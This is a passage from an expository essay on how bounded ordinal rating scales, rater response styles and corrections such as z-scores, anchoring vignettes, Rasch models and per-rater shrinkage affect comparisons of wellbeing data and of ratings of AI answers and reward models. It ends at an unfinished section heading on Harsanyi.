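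| System | Mean latent value | Standard deviation | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| Erratic, equally good | 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 |
| Erratic, slightly better | 5.0 | 2 | 4.23 |
| Erratic, much better | 5.6 | 2 | 4.48 |

The first erratic system equals the steady one in average quality, but its average score is half a point lower. The second is better than the steady system but still scores lower, and the third is better by more than a full step but has the same average score. In each case, the ceiling limits the scores of the erratic system's best answers, while its worst answers count in full.

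More ratings would only make these wrong results more precise. Liddell and Kruschke show that averaging several ordinal measures doesn't reduce the errors either, and that analysts who treat the scores as cardinal have no sure way to detect them. In star ratings of films, they found a pair for which a standard comparison of averages strongly favoured one film and ordered probit strongly favoured the other. Ordered probit also fitted the ratings much better. They recommend it, or a similar model, for all such data.

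That advice is sound when systems differ in spread and their values roughly follow a bell curve, as they were constructed to do in the table. If the distribution is skewed, ordered probit could be wrong too.

### A reversal on a five-point scale

Unequal steps on the scale can also reverse a comparison. Suppose system A scores 5 on 60% of items and 2 on the other 40%, for a mean of 3.8. System B always scores 4, so it leads by 0.2 points.

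Now suppose a 5 is worth x and the other scores keep their values. System A's mean becomes 0.6x + 0.8, which exceeds 4 when x is more than 5.33. More generally, A leads whenever the step from 4 to 5 is worth more than two thirds of the distance from 2 to 4. Few outstanding answers would be needed to reach 5.33. A's top-scored answers would average that much if one in twelve were worth 9, like answer C, and the rest were worth 5.

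How large a distortion is that? Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose a measure of how far a scale departs from equal steps. They take the gaps between neighbouring scores, rescale them to add up to 1, and compute

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation).

C is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. Here the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 1.33, or 0.231, 0.231, 0.231 and 0.308 after rescaling. The rescaled gaps have a standard deviation of 0.0333, and the maximum for a five-point scale is √3/4 ≈ 0.433, so C is about 0.077. The reversal therefore requires a scale that is just under 8% non-linear. Spreading the change over several gaps, with the top gap widened to 1.19 and the two below it narrowed to 0.90, lowers this to about 7.1%.

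Such a small distortion is very hard to notice. If all five scores are equally common, the original and stretched values have a correlation of 0.998. A high correlation between scores and some other measure of quality therefore doesn't show that the steps are equal enough to rank these two systems.

Some leads hold however the steps are spaced. For example, a third system that scores 5 on 70% of items and 4 on the rest would beat system B under any spacing. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, provide a general test. For two systems, it amounts to comparing the share of items that score at or below each level. If one system's share is never higher than the other's, no spacing can reverse the order. System A fails this test against B because it has more items at or below 2 but fewer at or below 4.

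The test assumes that a 5 represents the same underlying value on average, whichever system received it. If one system's 5s are barely above the cut point and another's are far above it, even a lead that passes the test could be wrong.

### Bond and Lang's objection

For Bond and Lang, such reversals are the normal case. They argue that almost any comparison of average happiness can change direction, even if everyone uses the scale in the same way and ordered probit fits perfectly. Their argument runs as follows:

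1. Suppose two groups' latent values follow bell curves with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂.
2. If the standard deviations differ, the cumulative curves cross at (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂)/(s₁ − s₂). Neither group is ahead at every level.
3. Stretching the line on one side of the crossing helps one group more than the other, and enough stretching reverses the order of the means.
4. The cut points move along with the values, so the stretched version predicts exactly the same answers, and no survey can choose between them.

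The order is safe only if the two spreads are exactly equal, which a finite sample can never establish.

One way to stretch the top of the line is to replace each value u with e^(cu). A group's mean becomes e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), which increases with the group's spread. A group with a lower original mean but a larger spread has the higher transformed mean once c exceeds twice the difference in original means divided by the difference in variances. If one group has both the higher mean and the larger spread, replacing u with −e^(−cu) stretches the bottom of the line instead and can reverse that order too.

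Bond and Lang apply this to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered housing vouchers to randomly chosen families in poor neighbourhoods. Some of the vouchers could be used only in areas with little poverty. If happiness in each group is assumed to follow a bell curve, families offered these restricted vouchers had a mean happiness of 0.60, and families without vouchers 0.44. But happiness varied more among the families without vouchers. The two means are equal when c is 1.33, and at any higher value the families without vouchers have the higher mean. This would make sense if most families gained from moving while a few had been extremely happy where they were.

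Other findings are harder to reverse. Surveys suggest that American women became less happy relative to men between the 1970s and the 2000s. Reversing this trend requires a c of about 3.9 at the bottom of the scale. At that setting, all happy people have values between −0.02 and 0, while 5% of people are below −250. Bond and Lang admit that this distribution is fairly skewed, but point out that it fits the survey just as well.

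*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2018) re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. The survey answers alone established none of them. Where the data allowed a test, Bond and Lang also rejected the assumption that different groups use the scale in the same way.

The mathematics holds for any ordinal scale, but it does not distinguish mild stretching of the scale from implausibly extreme stretching. *A Happy Probability*, a 2024 essay, argues that researchers should ask how close scores are to cardinal, not only whether they are ordinal or cardinal. Answering that question requires evidence about how people use scales.

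### Do feeling scores behave like measurements?

Some evidence comes from what people do after giving a score. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for 20 to 34 years. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health. The researchers then checked who moved house, separated, changed job or went to hospital the following year.

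In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts such as income, education and marital status. Some margins were small. For moving house in Germany, the two models explained 9.1% and 8.9% of the variation. The chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose, which is more relevant to the spacing of scores. Kaiser and Oswald found some curvature, but allowing for it barely improved the predictions.

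One would expect a straight line if people spaced their scores evenly and their chance of leaving changed evenly with their feelings. But two uneven relationships could also cancel out and produce a straight line. For example, people might squeeze a wide range of misery into the lowest scores, while very strong misery adds little to the chance of quitting a job. The method also can't distinguish between people who gave the same score. It shows how often people moved when they rated their happiness with their homes 10 out of 10, but not whether some of them were far happier than others.

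Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people directly how they spaced the scores on a rating scale. In April 2026, 1,127 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then placed markers for the scores along a line so that the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The two end markers were fixed and the others started at random positions. Among the 883 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, average non-linearity was 17%, after corrections for people who wanted equal steps and for those who put little effort into moving the markers. About 36% said they wanted perfectly equal steps, roughly another third had non-linearity below 20%, and few exceeded 50%.

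Other methods mostly gave lower figures. People who described the size of each gap in turn averaged 12%. Comparing people told to use equal steps with people given no such instruction also gave 12%. In another check, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then reported their height. The average height at each rating implied about 14%, and the same exercise with weight gave 17% and 24% in two surveys.

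These figures are only partly reassuring, because markers left at random would average only about 30%. Still, they rule out that most people use scales wildly unevenly. The ranking of systems A and B could reverse at 8%, which is less unevenness than the average person reported. If all of a 17% distortion fell on the top step of a five-point scale, a 5 would be worth 5.8, enough to turn a lead of up to 0.4 points for B into a lead for A. But C measures only how uneven the steps are, not which are wider. If the top step were narrower than the others, B's lead would grow.

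### How many published findings survive

Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with 28,522 estimated effects. About 60% of these effects could reverse direction if the points on the scale were unevenly spaced in some way. With the amount of unevenness that Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible (15–20%), about 25% of the effects could reverse.

Most of these effects were minor, and about 81% belonged to control variables that the papers never printed. Plausible spacings reversed almost none of the effects that the papers discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Kaiser and Vendrik had argued earlier that reversals require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and this seems right for well-established findings. System B's lead over A is easier to reverse because it is small and the two systems have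 different patterns of scores.

Statistical significance depended more on the assumed spacing between scale points than the direction of effects did. About 85% of effects with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under some plausible spacing, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 remained significant under any spacing.

The relative sizes of effects were less robust than their directions. Using data on 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. If the steps on the scale were equal, someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year. Allowing 20% non-linearity widened the estimate to a range of $186,000 to $312,000. The data clearly show that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but the income needed to offset it depends heavily on the spacing of the scale.

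Other survey scales have the same problem as happiness scales. Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 16 papers that used scales for trust, attitudes to risk, political preferences and other opinions. For 44–58% of those results, some spacing of the scale points could reverse the finding, compared with 41% for wellbeing papers in the same journals.

Ceiling effects are harder to rule out than rounding effects. Kaiser and Lepinteur checked whether grouping people into categories hid important differences, and found that whole-number and continuous scales gave nearly identical results. This is good evidence that rounding hides little, but both scales end at the same point, so comparing them can't show how much variation lies above it.

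### The case for a much wider top

Some researchers think the differences that rating scales do not show are large. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) argues that the worst pains are orders of magnitude more intense than mild ones, and that ordinary scales compress them. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) put the range of intensity at a factor of at least 100. A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which extreme values are more common than in a bell curve.

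Their evidence includes a pilot survey of 97 people recruited online. Each person recalled their most and second most intense experiences of pain and of pleasure, and scored them from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. They also said how many times more intense the first was than the second. Half of these stated ratios were 2 or more, for both pain and pleasure. Yet the average scores for pain were 9.1 and 7.7, a ratio of only about 1.2. More than 85% of people stated a larger ratio than their two scores implied.

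The ceiling makes this mismatch almost unavoidable. Someone who gives their second-worst pain a 7.7 and says the worst was twice as bad would have to rate the worst at 15.4. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy therefore propose that the scale has a kink, with people using it roughly evenly up to about 8 or 9 and then squeezing everything more intense into the remaining range.

Getting from these answers to a factor of 100 requires a bold extrapolation. If the most intense experience is twice as intense as the second, and each step down has the same ratio, six or seven steps cover a hundredfold range, but the survey didn't ask about the lower steps. "Five times worse" may also be a figure of speech, and a dozen or so people in each part of the survey scored their second most intense experience above their most intense one. Simulated experiences drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution matched the reported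 ratios better than those drawn from a bell curve, but exaggeration could produce the same pattern.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also point to the inventors of specialised pain scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who ranked insect stings by letting insects sting him, thought that each level of his index was about ten times as painful as the one below. On a scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is meant to be ten times as bad as a 5. These informed opinions describe how the inventors meant their scales to work, so they aren't independent measurements.

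The nearly straight lines that Kaiser and Oswald found are evidence against the view. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that satisfaction with a job or house may have a narrower range than pain, and that the chance of acting needn't rise in proportion to feeling. They also consider the evolutionary objection that intense feelings use energy and should be no stronger than necessary to guide behaviour. They answer that several causes of pain or pleasure may occasionally coincide, which would require spare capacity.

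Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure helps to show where the two sides conflict. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that analysts test whether their conclusions hold if the distance from 8 to 10 equals the distance from 0 to 8. That scale would be 25% non-linear, which is above average but within the range that individuals reported. If a 10 were worth 100 and the lower scores kept their usual values, the scale would be 90% non-linear, and very few people spaced their markers nearly that unevenly. But those people were spacing scores for life satisfaction, and nobody has run the same exercise for extreme pain.

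### What carries over to ratings of AI answers

The arithmetic applies to any bounded scale, including scores for chatbot answers. A developer comparing two systems by average score can run Kaiser and Vendrik's test, then calculate how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse the lead. This requires only the scores already collected, and would distinguish a lead like B's over A, which disappears at 8%, from one that no spacing can reverse.

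The 15–20% benchmark is harder to apply to ratings of AI answers. It comes from people judging their own lives on an 11-point scale, while raters of AI answers use various scales and often follow written definitions. For example, UltraFeedback's top two scores for instruction-following differ in whether an answer has minor deviations. That distinction is based on a type of fault, so it gives no reason to expect the step between the two scores to be any particular size. None of Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments involved judging text.

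Raters could easily do the marker exercise after scoring a batch of answers. Developers could also ask the same raters what they would pay for the better of two answers, to see whether moving from 4 to 5 was worth more than moving from 3 to 4. Following Kaiser and Oswald, they could also check whether scores have a linear relationship with behaviour, such as how often users abandon a chatbot after rating it.

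The existing evidence on AI ratings can't settle the question. HelpSteer2's score differences correlated strongly with stated preferences, but as the example of systems A and B shows, the kind of stretching that changes a ranking barely affects correlations. The heavy-tailed view has not been tested directly on AI ratings either. It seems unlikely to hold for two replies to the same greeting, but is more plausible for a dataset that mixes greetings with medical advice, where one improvement may matter hundreds of times more than another. The two CardinalPrefs values quoted earlier differ by a factor of nearly 50, although they may not be in the same units.

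If AI ratings resemble wellbeing data, clear differences between systems will usually keep their direction, but their sizes will be much less certain. That would be a minor problem for a leaderboard but a larger one for a reward model, because the sizes affect its training. Reward models with ordinal losses don't assume that the steps between scores are equal, but they learn from the same scores and so have no more information about what lies above the top score. To estimate that, developers need evidence from outside the scale, such as direct comparisons, prices or response times.

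## Correcting for raters who use the scale differently

Most estimates of latent values assume that all raters put their cut points in the same places. The strict and lenient raters in the first example put theirs in different places, so they gave the same answer a 3 and a 5. The simplest methods of adjusting for this need only the scores, while others need either extra questions or answers that several people have rated.

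### How much raters differ

Psychologists call these habits response styles. A severe rater gives lower scores than others would for the same thing. Extreme responders favour the ends of the scale, while some raters keep all their scores within a narrow band.

Ordinary ratings can't show how large these differences are, because somebody who reports low happiness may simply be unhappy. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, therefore used calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everybody. They put 18 of them to 3,358 online workers in the United States. Half were visual, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100, and half described an imaginary situation in the respondent's life. The researchers then modelled each person's scores as

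r − γ = α + β(w − γ) + error.

Here r is the person's score, w is the average score people give the same thing, and γ is a fixed point, about 60 in these data. The shifter α raises or lowers all of a person's scores, and the stretcher β widens or narrows the gaps between them.

Shifters had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so two people picked at random would differ by about 9 points on average when scoring something near 60, even without random error. About 95% of stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6. If the average person scores two things 20 points apart, someone with a stretcher of 0.4 scores them 8 points apart, and someone with 1.6 scores them 32 points apart.

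These habits are fairly stable. When people answered again about seven weeks later, roughly half of the variation in shifters and nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers persisted. Age, income, education and other background facts explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% in stretchers, so a developer can't correct for scale use by demographic group.

How people use a scale also depends on the question. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all the topics they asked about. Someone's scores for circles would therefore only partly predict how they score chatbot answers.

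Some raters use only a few prominent values of the scale, a pattern that shifting or stretching doesn't describe. Barrington Leigh (2024) studied this pattern in answers to life satisfaction questions and found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does it. The effect is large enough to help explain why earlier research found that education had little or no benefit for life satisfaction after adjusting for income.

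### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

If s is a score, m is the rater's mean score and d is the standard deviation of that rater's scores, the two simplest corrections are

centred score = s − m and z-score = (s − m)/d.

Centring each rater's scores on zero removes differences in severity, and z-scores also give every rater the same spread. In a typical use, *QoNext* (2025) collected ratings of AI answers from more than 70 people on a scale of 1 to 5, converted the ratings to z-scores to remove individual differences in scale use, and then rescaled the results to a range of 1 to 5.

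Suppose three raters score answers D, E and F from 0 to 100. The standard deviations of their scores are 20, 20 and 1.

| Rater | Scores for D, E, F | Centred | z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 40, 60, 80 | −20, 0, 20 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Strict | 20, 40, 60 | −20, 0, 20 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Contented | 92, 91, 90 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| F's average lead over D | 26 | 26 | 0.67 |

Centring makes the typical and strict raters agree exactly. It doesn't change F's average lead over D, because all three raters scored all three answers and each rater's severity affected D and F equally. Centring can change a comparison only when different people rate different answers.

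The z-score changes the result much more. The contented rater likes all three answers and prefers D by only 2 points, but after the correction this preference is as large as the typical rater's 40-point preference for F. If a second contented rater gave the same scores, D and F would tie on z-scores, even though F would still lead by 19 points on the raw scores.

The correction would be right if the contented rater saw large differences and squeezed them into a narrow band. The scores alone can't show whether that happened. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, standardising each person's ratings mixes differences in scale use with real differences in opinion. Centring has a milder version of the same problem, since it treats a rater who really is more pleased with the answers as lenient. A developer might still use z-scores to give every rater equal influence, but that is an ethical choice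 rather than a correction of measurement error.

Other rescalings based on a rater's own scores have the same weakness. *ReasonEdit* (2026) rejects plain z-scores as unsuitable for its ratings of critiques of edited images and uses percentiles instead. It replaces each score with its percentile among that annotator's scores, averages the percentiles across annotators, and converts the averages to points on a bell curve. This avoids assuming that the steps on the rating scale are equal, but the contented rater's 92 would still count as a top score and the 90 as a bottom one.

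### Reference items that everyone rates

Extra questions can show whether a contented rater is easily pleased or uses a narrow range of the scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. In one survey, respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then did the same for five imaginary people without clean drinking water. Alison's neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and seems likely to win, while Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.

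The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the vignettes, and that everyone sees the same amount of political influence in each vignette, apart from random error. If both assumptions hold, differences in how people rate Moses reflect only differences in scale use and random error.

King and colleagues then recode each person's self-rating by its place among the vignettes. With J vignettes, the code is 1 for a rating below the lowest vignette, 2 for a rating equal to it, 3 for one between the lowest and the next, and so on up to 2J + 1. The code depends only on order, so the steps of the scale don't need to be equal.

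Anchoring vignettes correct for differences in scale use by asking respondents to rate fictional people as well as themselves, then recoding each self-rating by where it falls among the respondent's ratings of those people. A 2002 survey used this method to compare how much say in government 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico felt they had. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election, yet on the raw scale the Chinese respondents reported having more say. The recoding reversed the order, because 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses, a fictional man who can't vote and feels that no one in government cares about his lack of clean water.

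For continuous scores, King and colleagues also give a linear version:

corrected score = (s − z₁)/(z₂ − z₁),

where z₁ and z₂ are the person's scores for a low and a high vignette. A developer could use a poor and a good reference answer in the same way. Suppose the typical rater gives these answers 30 and 90, and the strict rater gives them 10 and 70. For both raters, D, E and F become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83.

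The contented rater's result depends on how they score the references. If they also give the references 30 and 90, D and F become 1.03 and 1.00, still nearly equal. If they give the references 88 and 94, D and F become 0.67 and 0.33, a substantial difference that their narrow range of scores had hidden.

However, the second case divides by a gap of only 6 points. The professional translators' scores mentioned earlier changed by about that much when they rated the same translation twice, so chance could halve the gap or close it. Even with 18 calibration questions, Benjamin and colleagues found that estimates of a person's stretcher had an average standard error of 0.27, compared with a standard deviation of 0.38 between people's estimates. They advise against correcting individual scores and instead estimate averages, variances and correlations for whole groups.

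At that level the correction works well. People rated their own height from 0 to 100 and also reported it in feet and inches. The correction raised the match between the two from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. For weight, the match rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Correcting for scale use barely changed which groups were most satisfied with life, but it altered several results about anxiety.

Raters of AI answers could break the second assumption, because they may disagree about how good a reference answer is. If a rater dislikes the style of both references, the correction will treat that dislike as severity and raise all their other scores. Raters should disagree less about references with an obvious factual error or a plainly correct solution than about essays or advice.

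### Rasch models

Large projects rarely have every rater score every answer, and centring can then miss a rater's severity. Suppose a typical rater scores only answers D and E, giving them 40 and 60, and a strict rater scores only E and F, also giving them 40 and 60. Both raters average 50, so centring turns each pair into −10 and 10, and F leads D by 20. But the strict rater gave E 20 points less than the typical rater did. Adding 20 points to the strict rater's scores puts F at 80, which is 40 points ahead of D. Centring missed the severity because the strict rater had better answers to judge.

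Many-facet Rasch models use such overlaps to estimate severity and quality together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to summaries that people and language models rated on several qualities, using five categories:

log [P(c + 1)/P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c).

The left side is the log-odds of giving the score c + 1 instead of c. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the quality being judged, and τ(c) is the threshold between the two scores. If one rater's severity is 1 unit higher than another's, the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores fall by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A 4 from a severe rater therefore raises the estimate of θ more than a 4 from a lenient one. Each step between scores has its own threshold, so the model doesn't assume the steps are equal.

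The basic model corrects for a rater's severity but not for a tendency to stretch the scale, because it assumes that all raters have the same thresholds and are equally consistent. Newer versions let thresholds and consistency vary between raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that even these versions typically assume a rater's severity is the same for every subject and doesn't depend on the order of rating. Judges who avoid extreme scores early in a series, as Unkelbach describes, would violate that assumption.

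### How severe are model judges?

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which can differ in severity far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The most and least severe models differed by 219 points on average, yet every model's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not measure severity, because adding 200 points to every score leaves it unchanged.

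On English essays, the gap between the most and least severe models was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. The widest gap among 11 models will tend to exceed the gap between two people, but on a fairer measure of spread, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's. New versions of a model also shifted scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A developer who changed judges midway through a project could mistake such a shift for a change in answer quality.

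Sunkavalli corrected the models' scores using anchor essays that people had already scored, which work like King and colleagues' vignettes. Using 30 to 100 anchors removed most of the error that this method could correct. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made the results more stable but no more accurate.

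Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a Rasch model to place nine language models on a scale built from human judgements of hate speech. The human judgements cover 50,070 social media comments and come from 11,143 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. They gave the language models the same questions about 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from people, then estimated how severe a rater each language model was.

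In this study, a severe rater needs more evidence before giving a hateful rating. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged content more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. With a difference of 1.09, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring options were about three times GPT-5.4's for the same comment and question. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

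Subtracting one number per model would not fully correct these ratings. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but less readily labelled comments as dehumanising a group or calling for violence or genocide. For example, 65% of people but only 22% of models rated a comment that swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language as dehumanising. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions more literally, and that safety training makes them quick to apply the general label.

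Question order also affected the ratings. Asking about genocide first and sentiment last made the four least capable of the nine models significantly less likely to flag hate speech, and nearly halved GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving the more hateful rating. The results cover mostly English comments about one subject, and a model that readily flags hate speech could still rate helpfulness generously.

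### Partial pooling and the PEBS study

Correcting each rater separately works badly when a rater has given few scores. Partial pooling moves each rater's estimate towards the average for all raters, and further when there is less evidence about that rater. *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage; Raj, 2026) applies this idea to reward models.

The method has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences. For PRISM, Raj fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on 26,876 pairs of answers.
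2. For each rater, fit a line that predicts the rater's scores from the model's rewards: score = a × reward + b. The slope a shows how many points the rater adds per unit of reward, and the offset b shows how high the rater's scores are in general.
3. Blend each person's slope with the average slope, and do the same for the offsets.

The formula for the blend is

a(blended) = ω × a(own) + (1 − ω) × a(average), with ω = T/(T + V),

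where T is the variance of true slopes between raters and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. On PRISM, offsets vary between raters with a variance of about 116, and individual scores scatter around the average line with a variance of about 552. With n scores, V for the offset is then roughly 552/n. If somebody's own scores suggest an offset 20 points above average, the method keeps about 11 of those points after 6 scores and 18 after 46.

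Raj tested the method by predicting scores left out of the fitting, for 1,394 PRISM participants:

| Correction | Root mean squared error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, moved towards the average | 23.33 |

The last figure is 8.58% lower than the error with a single line for all raters. Most of that gain came from fitting raters separately, since separate lines without pooling already cut the error by 7.02%. Raters' severity mattered much more than how widely they spread their scores. Correcting only the offsets cut the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes cut it by 0.74%. On PRISM, the method is therefore largely a more cautious form of subtracting each rater's mean.

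The gain shrank in harder tests, to 7.55% when Raj predicted later scores from earlier ones and 5.88% when he left out whole conversations. In the latter test, a method that groups similar users achieved 8.13%, although it needs more computation per prediction. On PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%. PEBS did worse than a single line for everyone when it had only three scores per rater, and began to help at five. Separate lines without pooling needed about 20 scores per rater before they helped.

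Predictions improved for 71.9% of PRISM raters and worsened for 28.1%. They are likely to worsen for someone with unusual scoring habits and few scores, because the method moves their estimate towards an average that doesn't describe them. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when extreme views matter. Demographic groups can't replace individual estimates here, since only gender was reliably linked to offsets and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

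PEBS did not make the reward model any better at picking the answer that a rater preferred. Its accuracy was 68.34% before and after the correction. This follows from the formula, because the difference between two corrected scores is

(a × r₁ + b) − (a × r₂ + b) = a(r₁ − r₂).

If a is positive, the answer with the higher reward also has the higher corrected score. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after the correction, which did not change the measured accuracy.

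The correction can still change how confident a prediction is. The Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, mostly because of a minority of raters, and the loss on a typical pair barely changed. Raj attributes this to raters with unusual offsets. But a rater's offset, b, cancels when that rater compares two answers, so the gain should come from the slopes.

The method failed on some base models, though not on PRISM, where all three that Raj tried improved. The failures came from HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters. Raj treated the five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters, and trained reward models on one attribute at a time. The table shows how much PEBS reduced the error in predicting coherence:

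| Base model | Trained on coherence scores | Trained on verbosity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% | 43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% | 42% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% | 43% |

A negative figure means the error grew, so with Llama-3-8B it nearly tripled. The gain for Mistral-Small was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the two clear failures, the reward model gave nearly the same prediction for every answer. A line fitted to such predictions has a very uncertain slope, which may explain the errors, but Raj treats the link as an observation, not a proven cause. The coherence scores also offered little variation to learn from, since about 70% were at the maximum.

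PEBS also did little for MultiPref, whose raters chose among five ordered options. A formula Raj uses to forecast the benefit predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. The formula assumes ratings roughly follow a bell curve, which five categories don't allow.

### Why ties at the top remain

Centring, z-scores, the linear vignette formula and PEBS all apply a linear function to a rater's scores. In the running example, the first rater gave both B and C a 5, so any linear correction turns both scores into a × 5 + b. The correction may move both to 4 or 7, but they stay tied whatever a and b are, because identical scores contain no information for separating the two answers.

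Capped scores can also distort the correction. Suppose a generous rater would score three answers 95, 110 and 125 on an open scale, but the scale stops at 100, so they record 95, 100 and 100. The recorded mean is 98.3 instead of 110, and the standard deviation is 2.9 instead of 15. The z-scores are −1.15, 0.58 and 0.58. The gap between the first two answers has grown from 1 standard deviation to 1.73, while the equal gap between the second and third has disappeared. The cap would also make a slope fitted to this rater's scores too flat.

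Benjamin and colleagues largely avoided this problem by labelling the ends of their scale "lowest level possible" and "highest level possible" and choosing calibration questions with moderate answers. Few responses reached the limits, and allowing for censoring hardly changed their estimates. PRISM, by contrast, has many scores of exactly 100, and PEBS treats each one as an ordinary value.

A Rasch model can separate two answers that one rater scored equally, but only by using other raters' scores. The strict rater in the first example gave B a 3 and C a 5, which shows that C is better. If that rater had also given both answers a 5, the model could not have separated them.

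## Deciding whether one person's top score equals another's

Statistical corrections can show that two raters use a scale in the same way, but not that an answer matters equally to both when they each give it a 5. Anyone who adds or averages scores across people has to assume how strongly one person's preferences count relative to another's, and economists have argued since the 1930s over whether evidence could ever settle that question. Some methods avoid the comparison by giving everyone equal influence, but that is an ethical choice with its own drawbacks.

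### Six people, two answers

Suppose six people judge a new pair of answers, A and B. Five of them value A at 4 and B at 3. The sixth values A at 1 and B at 11, perhaps because the answers are recipes and only B includes a warning about an ingredient that would make this person ill. Assume for now that a unit of value means the same for everyone.

| Method | The five people's support for A | The sixth person's support for B | Result |
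|---|---|---|---|
| True totals | 5 × 1 | 10 | B by 5 |
| Scores from 1 to 5, one point per unit | 5 × 1 | 4 | A by 1 |
| Range normalisation | 5 × 1 | 1 | A by 4 |
| Majority vote | 5 votes | 1 vote | A by 4 votes |

On the 1-to-5 scale, the sixth person's 11 becomes a 5, and this ceiling alone reverses the result. A 1-to-6 scale would produce a tie, and a 1-to-7 scale would put B ahead by 1. Range normalisation rescales each person's values so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1.

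The first two methods add up different people's units, so they assume the units are comparable. If the sixth person's units were only 0.4 times as large as everyone else's, the true totals would favour A by 1. Range normalisation uses units only within each person, and a majority vote doesn't use them at all. Both replace the assumption about units with a rule that each person should count equally.

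### Robbins: no test can compare two people

Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, denied that comparisons of satisfaction between people belong to science. He was disputing a popular argument for redistribution, which held that people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction.

Robbins accepted that we can test claims about one person's preferences. If two observers disagree about which of two goods somebody prefers, they can ask, or watch what the person does. But these methods cannot settle whether one person gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than another gets from £2,000, because each may claim to gain more and neither can look into the other's mind. A blood test would not settle it either, because it would measure only their blood.

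People often compare satisfactions in daily life, but Robbins thought they were following conventions. Western democracies assume, for purposes such as taxation, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins wrote that if a high-caste person claimed to get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as lower-caste people do, we could call the claim hateful but couldn't refute it. The six-person example includes the same kind of claim, that the sixth person's preference is ten times as strong as anybody else's.

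Robbins accepted the egalitarian convention as convenient, and believed that modern societies built on any other assumption were unstable. He also argued that proving a policy raised total satisfaction wouldn't show that anyone ought to adopt it. In his later reply to the economist Roy Harrod, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997), he called the practical implications of their differences very slender. Many economists nevertheless came to avoid comparing utility between people altogether, a habit that Ng (1997) describes as a strong bias and argues against.

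### Harsanyi: an equal chance of being anyone

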